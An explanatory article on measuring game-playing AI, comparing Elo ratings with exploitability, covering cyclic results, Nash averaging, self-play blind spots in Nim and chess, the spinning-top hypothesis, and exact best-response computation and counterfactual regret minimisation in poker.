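# Playing strength and exploitability in game-playing AI

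## What Elo ratings and exploitability measure

Playing strength and exploitability measure how well a program plays games. Playing strength is how often the program beats the opponents it ordinarily meets. Researchers usually report it as an Elo rating, a single number per player, fitted to game results. Exploitability is how much the program loses, beyond what the game makes unavoidable, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Chess and Go programs have traditionally had Elo ratings, while poker research has relied more on exploitability. The two measures often improve together, but a program can win nearly all its rated games and still have a weakness that one particular opponent can use repeatedly.

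### Games, strategies and self-play

This section covers two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. A strategy, called a policy in machine learning, gives a probability to each legal move in every situation a player can face. The situation is the board in chess and Go, but in poker it is only what the player has seen, because the opponent's cards are hidden. Good players of imperfect-information games like poker often have to randomise their moves to avoid revealing their cards.

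Most programs in this field learn by self-play, meaning they play against current or recent versions of themselves. The best-known method is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to look ahead, exploring promising lines more often and counting how many times it tries each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that this works because the network and search together play better than the network alone, so their games give the network examples better than its own play. The network is trained to predict the search's move counts and the final result, and the improved network then guides the next searches. Repeating this loop can take a program from random moves to superhuman play without any human games.

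A search's visits are the number of positions it examines before a move, and a user can change this number after training. Jones varied visits from 1 to 512 for fixed networks that played Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges of a board, and found that larger searches made the same network substantially stronger. On a 9×9 board, ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search. But the program trains only against opponents that play much as it does, and the training loop has no step for finding the opponent that would trouble it most.

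### Elo ratings

The Elo system comes from tournament chess. It gives each player a rating R and predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player's expected score is 50% against an opponent with an equal rating, about 76% with a 200-point lead, and about 91% with a 400-point lead. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. Jones fixed the scale for small Hex boards by using an existing program that plays them perfectly as the zero point. No such program is available for Go or StarCraft.

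Ratings can be fitted in two ways. The online method, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, uses for fighting games, adjusts the ratings after every game. If p is the predicted chance that A wins and s is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), then

new R_A = R_A + k(s − p)

where the constant k sets the size of the step. An upset moves the ratings a lot and an expected win hardly moves them. The batch method collects all the results first and then finds the ratings under which the formula makes those results most likely.

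In both cases, the fit has to reproduce many win rates from far fewer numbers. A hundred players form 4,950 pairs, each with its own true win rate, but their ratings have only 99 independent differences. The fit is good when strength is close to one-dimensional and poor when results are cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a 2018 analysis of matches among about 200 chess programs in which the statistical model behind the Elo formula fitted poorly. Still, in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) found Elo consistently reliable for ranking agents from limited data, on both synthetic scores and scores from Atari games, despite its known failures in theory. Their test measured how quickly a method recovers an overall ranking, which does not involve a worst-case opponent.

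A rating is therefore relative to a pool of opponents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that changing the pool can also change how the players in it rank.

### Best response, game value and exploitability

Exploitability replaces the pool with a single opponent, the worst one possible. Write u(τ, σ) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy τ against an opponent who uses σ. A best response to σ is the strategy τ that makes this payoff as large as possible. The opponent, for its part, would like to choose σ so that even a best response earns little. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the two players' aims meet at one number, the value of the game:

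v = min over σ of max over τ of u(τ, σ) = max over τ of min over σ of u(τ, σ)

A pair of strategies that attains this value is a Nash equilibrium. Neither player gains by deviating from it, and a player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy gets at least the game value on average, even from an opponent who knows the strategy in full. In a symmetric game, or one in which the players take each seat half the time, that value is zero: nobody can do better than break even. The exploitability of a strategy is what it gives away beyond this:

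exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(τ, σ) − v

It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for every other.

Papers report exploitability in different ways. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) defines it for one strategy, as above. But a full solution of a game has a strategy for each seat, and *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) adds the two players' losses together. This sum, known as NashConv or the duality gap, can be calculated without knowing the game value. The value to one player is minus the value to the other, so the two cancel and only the best responses' winnings remain. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) halve the sum. The halved figure is the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent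 who plays half the games from each seat.

Ding, finally, uses the best response's raw win rate as the exploitability of a fighting-game agent. The derivation counts a win as 1 and anything else as 0 but keeps the game value at 0, although the game's own rewards are +1 and −1. On that scale a perfect player in a symmetric game without draws scores 0.5 rather than 0. Suppose a best response wins 80% of its games from either seat of such a game. The same weakness then appears in the literature as any of these figures:

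| Convention | Figure |
|---|---|
| Raw win rate of the best response | 0.80 |
| Exploitability, win = 1 and loss = 0 (game value 0.5) | 0.30 |
| Exploitability, win = +1 and loss = −1 (game value 0) | 0.60 |
| Average over both seats, payoffs ±1 | 0.60 |
| Sum over both seats (NashConv), payoffs ±1 | 1.20 |

In poker the unit is usually chips or big blinds (the larger of the two standard forced bets) per hand.

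### Rock-paper-scissors and the rating pool

Rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1, has a value of zero. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always throws paper wins every round. A player who throws each shape a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because any reply wins, draws and loses equally often. A player who throws rock half the time and the others a quarter each loses an average of 1/2 − 1/4 per round to an opponent who always throws paper, so its exploitability is 0.25.

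In a pool where everyone else always throws rock, always-paper scores 100% against the rock players and the uniform player scores 50%, counting a draw as half a win. A fitted Elo rating puts the uniform player level with the rock players. If always-paper plays only rock players, its rating rises without limit, because no finite rating difference predicts a certain win. The only unexploitable player in the pool is therefore rated below one that would lose every round to scissors. If scissors players replace the rock players, always-paper drops to the bottom, although neither it nor the uniform player has changed its strategy.

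If a smaller pool contains only always-paper, the uniform player and always-rock, and they meet each other equally often, the best-fitting ratings are about 263, 131 and 0. These ratings reproduce each player's total score but get the individual pairings wrong. They predict that always-paper beats always-rock 82% of the time, though it always wins, and that it scores 68% against the uniform player, though the two break even.

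Something similar happens in Leduc hold'em, a research poker game with six cards. Caen and colleagues built twelve flawed opponents by shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy, for instance towards raising. The most reckless had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds per hand (2.52 as a NashConv), yet the equilibrium strategy won only 0.018 per hand against it. Across all twelve opponents, the equilibrium strategy's results lay between −0.047 and +0.041, roughly what chance would produce if the true average were zero. The flawed opponents chose only moves that the equilibrium strategy also uses, but at the wrong frequencies, and all those moves earn the same on average against an equilibrium player. An agent trained to adapt to its opponents won 0.839 per hand against the most reckless one and would have topped any league table that included enough players like that opponent.

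Rock-paper-scissors against these twelve opponents favors exploitable players, though. In larger games, a weak player also makes moves that lose against everybody, and Rudolph and colleagues observe that even players with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. So an equilibrium player's rating need not be average in every game, but it does not show what makes the player safe.

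Head-to-head results can also make a weak player look stronger than it is. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method and matched it against a near-equilibrium strategy, which won a payoff of 0.72 per game. The agent's exact NashConv was 4.78, so best responses would have won an average of 2.39 per game over the two seats, more than three times as much. A player who chose moves at random had a NashConv of 4.74, making it slightly less exploitable than the agent.

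### Why large games yield only a lower bound

Computing an exact best response requires the whole game tree, working backwards from the ends of the game. Each of the responder's decisions depends on the value of every continuation and, where cards or pieces are hidden, on the probability of each hidden state given how the fixed strategy plays. The computation therefore requires the fixed strategy's behavior at every point in the game. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is practical only if a table of all the information sets (situations as a player sees them) fits in memory and a computer can traverse the full tree.

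Exploitability is easy to compute exactly in Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute it exactly for five games with millions of information states, and these run in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Timbers and colleagues describe the computation as barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 decision points and Go about 10^170, which are too many for any computer to traverse fully, however fast.

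Researchers train an opponent instead. Once somebody freezes one player's strategy, that player becomes part of the environment, and finding a best response turns into an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The frozen agent is the victim and the agent trained only to beat it is the exploiter (the Go papers call it an adversary). No exploiter can earn more than a best response, so

exploiter's average payoff − game value ≤ exploitability of the victim

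which makes the exploiter's score a lower bound. Success and failure therefore carry very different weight. An exploiter that wins has proved a weakness: the victim is fixed, anyone can replay the match as often as they like, and it does not matter how the exploiter came by its strategy. When an exploiter fails, the victim may be sound, or the training may have been too short, or the algorithm unsuited to the game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), whose authors trained a separate exploiter for each bidding position against their Liar's Poker agent, attaches this same warning to its figures.

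Where the exact exploitability is known, researchers can check how much of it an exploiter misses. The learned exploiters of Timbers and colleagues recovered 86% of the NashConv of a random player in Leduc. In a version of no-limit hold'em with a reduced set of bets, they recovered only 69% of the NashConv of a player who always calls, though always calling is a very obvious weakness. A strong agent's flaws are presumably harder to find.

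Training several exploiters against an agent can give a better estimate of its exploitability than training one. Holeček and Lisý train ten from each seat, play 100,000 games with each, and add the best result from each seat. They call the sum a "budgeted lower bound" and warn against comparing it with figures obtained at any other budget. In Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, the bound was 0.17 in payoff for their method and 0.50 for one of the baselines, but they saw no difference in win rate in direct matches. They reasonably trust the exploiters more, because the matches did not test the worst case. However, these bounds show only which agent better resists exploiters at that budget, and a longer search could reverse the order.

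Even exact exploitability can fail to separate strong programs from weak ones. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns both have the worst possible exploitability, because both lose every game to a best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest recording how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win.

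## Why a highly rated player can be easy to beat

A program at the top of a rating list can lose nearly every game to one particular opponent. One reason is that a single rating per player cannot represent cyclic results, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A program that learns from its own games also learns little about positions those games seldom reach. In games like poker, an opponent can also profit from a player's predictable choices, even if each choice looks sensible.

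### Transitive and cyclic results

Suppose a pool contains 99 ordinary players of equal strength, a champion and a specialist. The champion beats each ordinary player 95% of the time. The specialist loses to each of them 99% of the time but beats the champion 97% of the time. By the Elo formula, the champion is about 512 points above the ordinary players and the specialist about 798 below them, so the specialist's predicted chance of beating the champion is about 0.05%. The champion wins about 94% of its games on average across its 100 opponents, and only its games against the specialist reveal the weakness. With payoffs of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the champion's exploitability is at least 0.94.

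Including the games between the champion and the specialist in the fit barely improves the prediction. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) showed that Elo ratings fit best exactly when each player's predicted total score equals its actual total, and a total does not record which opponents the points came from. If everyone in the pool plays everyone else equally often, the best fit puts the champion 479 points above the ordinary players and the specialist 678 below them. The specialist's predicted chance of beating the champion rises to only 0.13%.

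The same paper splits a table of results into a part that ratings can express and a part that they cannot. First, turn each win probability into log-odds:

A_ij = log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij))

This is positive when player i is the favourite against player j, and A_ji = −A_ij. Next, average each player's row over all n players to get a rating r_i. Every entry is then a sum of two terms:

A_ij = (r_i − r_j) + C_ij

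The difference r_i − r_j is the transitive part and C_ij is the cyclic part. Each player's cyclic entries average zero, so a player who does better than the ratings predict against some opponents must do worse against others. Elo ratings can reproduce the whole table only if the cyclic part is zero everywhere, which requires odds to multiply. If the champion beats an ordinary player at 19 to 1, and the ordinary player beats the specialist at 99 to 1, then the champion must beat the specialist at 1,881 to 1, which gives the specialist's 0.05% chance of winning.

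In Elo points, the transitive part puts the champion about 1,272 ahead of the specialist, while the cyclic part favors the specialist by about 1,876. The champion's cyclic part is only 19 points against each ordinary player. The champion's exploitability therefore depends on its matchup with the specialist, the only entry in the table that isn't close to transitive.

Real Go programs have produced such a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program called Zen. The cycle involved Zen and two AlphaGo versions, one using a value network (which estimates who will win) and one using a policy network (which proposes moves). Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while the researchers' extended rating, mElo, predicted the right one in all three. mElo gives each player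 two further numbers, a and b, and adds a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j to the rating difference between players i and j.

| Pairing | Observed win rate of the first player | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

A table of win rates can have a cyclic part even when no players form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the order is clear, but multiplying the odds, as Elo does, gives A a 69% chance against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often transitive but not additive in this way, and splits the table without requiring the transitive part to be an Elo score. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), that split gives at most one transitive component but possibly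 many cyclic ones, and real games tend to have both kinds.

### Nash averaging

Elo also depends on how many similar players are in the pool, so anyone can raise an agent's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove this dependence. It starts with a table of the log-odds of each player beating each other player, and treats the table as a game between two people. Each person picks a player, or a probability mix of players, and wants their pick to be the favourite. The method finds the equilibrium mix for this game, using the most evenly spread one if there are several. A player's rating is its average log-odds of beating opponents drawn from that mix.

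If one player beats all the others, the mix consists of that player alone. In the example with the specialist, the mix is 41.7% champion, 31.6% ordinary players and 26.7% specialist. The 99 ordinary players together get the same weight that one of them would get alone. All 101 players break even against this mix, so they all get a rating of zero. The tie shows that the champion is beatable, but it also gives the specialist the same rating as the champion, even though the specialist loses to 99 of its 100 opponents, so Elo is better for forecasting ordinary games.

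Nash averaging still uses only the strategies in its pool, so somebody has to find or train the specialist before a rating of this kind can take it into account. If the specialist is removed, the champion ranks alone at the top, with the same weakness as before. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, make the general point that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, a table with only rock and paper looks transitive. The 2018 paper warns that the method is only as good as its data, and notes that a small change in the results can make the equilibrium mix change abruptly.

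### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Cycles can also mislead training. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest predecessor has also improved against all the earlier ones. This holds in transitive games but fails in their disc game, where each agent is a point in a disc and the payoff to v against w is v_1·w_2 − v_2·w_1. Every agent loses to another one part of the way round the disc, so self-play can keep circling, with each new agent beating the last, without getting stronger overall.

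Self-play can leave weaknesses even when it does not cycle through strategies, because the program learns mainly from positions that arise in its own games. Suppose a program misjudges one kind of position so badly that it loses every game where that position arises, although it should win them all, and that this happens once in a billion self-play games. The error lowers its average score by one win per billion games, which is less than a millionth of an Elo point between equal players. A training run of 50 million games has about a 95% chance of never reaching the position, which would leave the program with no example from which to correct the mistake. Rating matches against ordinary opponents are just as unlikely to reveal it.

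An opponent who can steer the game into a rare position where the program always loses will win every time. The opponent can do this if its own moves are what make the position rare. Suppose the route requires nine moves from the opponent, each with a one-in-ten chance in self-play, while the program always makes the same replies. Self-play would follow this route about once in a billion games, but an opponent who chooses those moves on purpose can follow it in every game. If that opponent gets the order wrong in a tenth of its games and loses all of those, it still wins 90%, with no other skill. If the rare moves were the program's own, the opponent could not force them and would have to wait for them to occur.

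A tree search during play can correct some of these errors, but it relies on the same network to choose which moves to focus on. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives an example from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In a position from one of its games against Stockfish, White had a forced checkmate in five moves. The network ranked a different first move higher, and the search had still not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis note that the older alpha-beta search that conventional chess engines use would typically find it almost at once.

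### Self-play on Nim

Zhou and Riis chose Nim for their main experiments because its perfect strategy is known, so they could compare a program's rating with what it had learned. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Adding the heap sizes in binary without carrying shows who is winning. If the sum is zero, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, that player can win by making a move that brings the sum to zero. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

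Researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps, allowing 50, 60 and 100 visits per move. After each round of training, the new version played its stored predecessors, and the results determined its Elo rating. The ratings rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, they rose but stalled after about 420 rounds.

The value network, which estimates who is winning, correctly judged 90% of positions with five heaps and a little over 60% with six. With seven heaps it was right about half the time, no better than chance, and the policy network's top-ranked move was hardly more often correct than a random one. The seven-heap board has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess or Go. Zhou and Riis conclude that the program had memorised lines of play that came up often in its own games. Each version only had to beat its predecessors,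 which hadn't learned the rule either, so the ratings could rise without the program learning it.

On the opening five-heap board, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%, but it could be wrong just one move later. If the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, the second player can win by taking seven from the heap of nine. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. After more than four million simulated lines of play, the search had given the winning move about 0.0002% of its visits, or roughly nine. This position presumably came up rarely, because the program almost always opens by taking the heap of nine. In one six-heap position, however, more search corrected the network's mistake after about 65,000 visits.

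Two control experiments suggest that the main difficulty was the rule the networks had to learn. Nim's winning rule depends on whether each binary digit occurs an odd or even number of times, and neural networks are known to learn such parity rules poorly. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap board, the tables reached 80% accuracy, and the one for moves was about twice as accurate as the policy network. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the same networks learned it within ten rounds. However, the study used only one type of network, which is sensitive to the order of the heaps even though order does not matter in Nim. Other networks or newer versions of AlphaZero might do better.

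Poor knowledge of a game's positions does not always make a player exploitable either. Zhou and Riis distinguish an expert, who finds the best move in every legal position, from a champion, who gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. (This is a much stricter sense of "champion" than in the rating example.) Consider Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two, after which every move removes a single counter. A player who has learned only this opening move cannot lose when moving first, even if it would be helpless in other positions. Zhou and Riis measure this kind of mastery by self-play Elo rating, but that rating covers only games against a program's predecessors, while their definition requires success against any opponent.

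### Games that require randomised play

In poker, predictability is a weakness. If a player makes large bets only with strong hands, an opponent who notices can fold every time. The player has to bluff with some weak hands, at a frequency that makes calling and folding equally good for the opponent. An opponent can exploit any fixed rule that removes this uncertainty, even if each bet looks reasonable. The right frequencies are hard to learn from results alone, because a player using the wrong ones may lose almost nothing against an equilibrium player, as with the flawed Leduc hold'em players of Caen and colleagues.

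In Go and chess, an unexploitable strategy can be completely deterministic, because both players see everything and move in turn. In principle, one can work backwards from the final positions and label every earlier position with the result of perfect play. A player who always chooses a move that preserves that result is playing an equilibrium strategy and so cannot be exploited.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from always throwing rock to always throwing paper only exchanges one weakness for another. In Go, a perfect player who takes each colour equally often never averages below 50% against anybody. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three players in the cycle must therefore be making mistakes, and in principle each could correct them without opening a new weakness. In practice nobody knows perfect play on the full Go board, so a correction may well introduce new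 errors. StarCraft is closer to poker than to Go, since players act at the same time and do not see everything their opponents do. Balduzzi and colleagues list StarCraft and poker among the games where cycles often arise.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

If cycles became rare among very strong players, a high rating would offer some protection against specialists. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that cycles do become rare at that level in most games people play for enjoyment. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at each skill level. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in turn. It narrows again near perfect play because skill matters more than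 style there.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist, but not that they shrink among the strongest players. The proof constructs a set of players, each with its own number. A player uses its early moves to announce its number in code, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win. Both then play to produce that result, losing on purpose if necessary. If a game leaves room for each player to send n bits of information while either can still win, such players can produce any table of results for up to 2^n strategies, including one in which all the strategies form a single cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies. In Go, players can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones in their own halves of the board, which gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These players are weak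 because they are often not trying to win, so the proof concerns cycles in the middle of the skill range.

The evidence for the narrow upper end comes from samples of players. For each of eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. They included some players that tried to lose. The ninth sample was 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. They measured width by finding an equilibrium of the table of results, setting aside all the players it uses as the first cluster, and repeating the process with the rest. In all nine samples, the largest clusters were in the middle. In Colonel Blotto, a game studied in game theory in which players secretly divide troops among battlefields, the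 clusters instead kept growing towards the strongest play, because good players have to randomise over more and more options. A tiny version of poker showed a similar pattern.

The hypothesis also affects how large a population of strategies training needs. Czarnecki and colleagues consider a game divided into layers, where every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces a member with a new strategy that beats all the current members. They prove that this reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer. If the strongest member is already above the widest layer, the population only needs to be as large as that member's layer. In a game without cycles, each layer holds one strategy, so a population of one, which is ordinary self-play, is enough.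 A program that starts out strong, through search or by imitating human games, begins in a higher layer and needs a smaller population.

Simulations on the sampled games showed a similar threshold. Small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost every game. In the disc game, no population size was enough. The result supports methods that train against many stored opponents, such as PSRO, but it does not show how many opponents are needed. Real games are not so neatly layered, and finding the width of the widest layer would require searching the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game.

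Records of human play are also consistent with this pattern. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang objected in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) that the original samples contained only artificial players, who can play differently from humans. They analysed over a billion online chess games and found that cycles were most common at middling ratings, around where most players are, and rarer at higher and lower ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

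None of this evidence tests a strong player against an opponent trained to beat it. Human players in an open pool rarely prepare for a single, unchanging opponent, and the search programs in the board-game samples were not built to beat any particular player. In the earlier pool of 101 players, this clustering method puts everyone in one large cluster when the specialist is present, although it would put the champion alone at the top without it. The AlphaStar sample did include agents trained to find weaknesses, and Czarnecki and colleagues note that cycles began to appear as those agents entered the population. They also caution that this sample reflects AlphaStar's training more than the structure of StarCraft. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found that the number of cyclic relations in the AlphaStar league was strongly correlated with strength, unlike in Hex.

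A superhuman rating does not show that a program is close to perfect play, where cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) may disappear. The Go program KataGo is superhuman, but it has lost to weak players trained specifically to beat it.

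## Poker: exploitability computed exactly, then estimated

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em was the first large game in which researchers could compare competition results with exact exploitability. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means the rules fix the size of every bet. Before each hand, one player puts in a big blind and the other a small blind of half that size. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins.

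Programs have competed at this game in the Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2006. Most entrants tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium, so they were aiming for low exploitability, but they could only check their progress by playing each other. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to measure exploitability directly.

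### An exact best response in 76 processor-days

Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, counting both players' cards. The usual best-response computation visits every state, which would take ten years at three billion states per second.

Johanson and colleagues instead worked through the public tree, which shows the bets and shared cards but not the players' private cards. Each point in the tree covers up to 1,326 possible hands for each player. As the computation moves down the tree, it tracks how likely the fixed strategy is to have bet this way with each hand the opponent might hold. At the end of each line of play, it uses these probabilities to value every hand the responder might hold, then passes those values back up the tree. Where the responder acts, it keeps the value of the best action for each hand separately. Where the opponent acts or a card is dealt, it adds up the values of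 the branches. The usual method does the same arithmetic but looks up the opponent's probabilities again for every hand the responder might hold. The researchers estimated that avoiding those repeated lookups made the computation about 110 times faster.

Johanson and colleagues also found a quicker way to value the final hands. Once all five shared cards are out, each player has 1,081 possible hands, and comparing every pair takes over a million steps. They instead sorted the hands by strength and moved up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent holds something weaker or stronger, and corrected for pairs of hands that need the same card. This method was 7.7 times faster. Treating hands that differ only in interchangeable suits as the same shrank the public tree by a factor of 21.5. They then split the tree into 24,570 independent parts, which 72 processors could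 finish in just over a day.

### Competition results and exact exploitability

The table lists seven programs from the 2010 competition and four trivial strategies. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), and exploitability is averaged over the two seats. Always folding loses 750 mbb, because the player gives up the small blind in half the hands and the big blind in the other half. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb.

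| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (IRO) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (TBR) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |
| Always fold | – | 750 |
| Always call | – | 1,163 |
| Call or raise, half each | – | 2,407 |
| Always raise | – | 3,698 |

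Rockhopper was the top-ranked program, but it was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO lost 9 mbb to Rockhopper while GS6 lost 37, yet PULPO was more exploitable. PULPO does not randomise its play, which makes it easier to exploit but helps it win more from weak opponents. It won the competition's bankroll event, which ranked programs by their total winnings against the other entrants.

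In 2008, Polaris became the first program to beat professionals in a meaningful match of limit hold'em, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). Johanson and colleagues found that the exploitability of Polaris's five strategies ranged from 227 to 264 mbb, about five times what a professional hopes to win. These figures assume a best response, which uses complete knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without that knowledge was unlikely to win even the 135 mbb available against the least exploitable program.

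### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Many of these programs used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Brown and Sandholm call the most popular way to solve large games with hidden information. CFR is a form of self-play. It keeps a running total for every action in every situation, recording how much better the player would have done by always taking that action there. This difference is the action's regret. One round of CFR works as follows:

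1. Play the current strategy for both players. In the first round, every action is equally likely.
2. For each situation and action, compute the average payoff from taking that action and then continuing with the current strategy. Multiply this by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to the situation. The player's own earlier choices do not count, as if the player had been trying to get there, which is why the method is called counterfactual.
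3. Subtract the value of the current strategy in that situation, weighted in the same way. Add the difference to the action's total regret.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals, and give the others a probability of zero. If no total is positive, make all actions equally likely again.

Suppose there are two chips in the pot at the end of a hand. The bettor is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent's hand is in between. The bettor always bets one chip with the unbeatable hand and must choose how often to bluff with the worthless one. Counting from this point, a successful bluff wins 2 chips, a called bluff loses 1, and checking (not betting) earns nothing. The opponent wins 3 chips by calling a bluff, loses 1 by calling the unbeatable hand, and earns nothing by folding.

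In round 1, the bettor bluffs half the time and the opponent calls half the time. A bluff earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average. The bettor has the worthless hand half the time, so the weighted value is 0.25. The current strategy is worth 0.125, so bluffing has a regret of +0.125 and checking has a regret of −0.125. The opponent faces the unbeatable hand with weight 0.5 and a bluff with weight 0.25, so calling is worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and also has a regret of +0.125.

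| Round | Bluffs | Calls | Total regret: bluff, check | Total regret: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.125, −0.125 | +0.125, −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.125, +0.375 | +0.125, −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.250, +0.500 | +0.125, −1.000 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −0.750, +0.500 | +0.125, −0.500 |

The bettor soon stops bluffing, but the opponent keeps calling until round 7, when its calling rate drops to 20% and bluffing becomes profitable again. The strategies can keep swinging from round to round, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. At equilibrium in this example, the bettor bluffs with a third of the worthless hands and the opponent calls two-thirds of the time. At those rates, bluffing earns the same as checking, and calling earns the same as folding. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each round. Here, that change alone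 would lower the calling rate to 38% by round 4.

### Abstraction and overtraining

Limit hold'em was too large for the 2010 competitors to run CFR on the whole game, so they solved a smaller version, called an abstraction. A typical abstraction sorts hands into buckets by strength and chance of improving, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. CFR drives exploitability towards zero in the abstract game, but in the real game the opponent can tell apart hands that the program treats as the same.

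Finer buckets can make a program more exploitable, but this seems to be uncommon. In 2009, Waugh and colleagues found that splitting buckets in a toy poker game sometimes produced much more exploitable strategies. Johanson and colleagues saw no such reversal in limit hold'em. They tried four bucketing methods, and larger abstractions had lower exploitability with all four, though the gains gradually shrank. The University of Alberta's programs also became steadily less exploitable over four years as their abstractions grew. Kim and Sandholm found the same general pattern in two smaller games, a version of Kuhn poker with 256 cards and a version of Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks.

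In limit hold'em, longer training eventually made strategies more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues tracked strategies from two abstractions of equal size over billions of CFR iterations. Exploitability in the full game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. They describe this as overfitting. The extra training fitted the strategy more closely to an opponent who also groups hands into buckets, but a best response in the full game can treat each hand separately.

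Solving a game with slightly altered payoffs could produce a strategy that was less exploitable in the ordinary game. Some of Polaris's strategies came from games whose payoffs the researchers had deliberately altered to encourage aggressive play. With a 7% bonus for winning, exploitability in the ordinary game fell from 235 to 227 mbb. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may have masked some of the abstraction's errors.

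In 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin avoided the problem by running CFR+ on the full game. Lisý and Bowling describe the resulting program, Cepheus, as having essentially solved limit hold'em, meaning its exploitability is close to zero. The computation took over 900 processor-years, more than 4,000 times as long as it took to measure a strategy's exploitability in 2011. The strategy filled 11 terabytes.

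### No-limit hold'em and local best response

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of their remaining chips. A single situation can allow thousands of different bets, which makes an exact best response impossible to compute. Programs therefore use an abstraction for bets as well as cards. They consider only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot, and translate any other bet into a similar one from that set.

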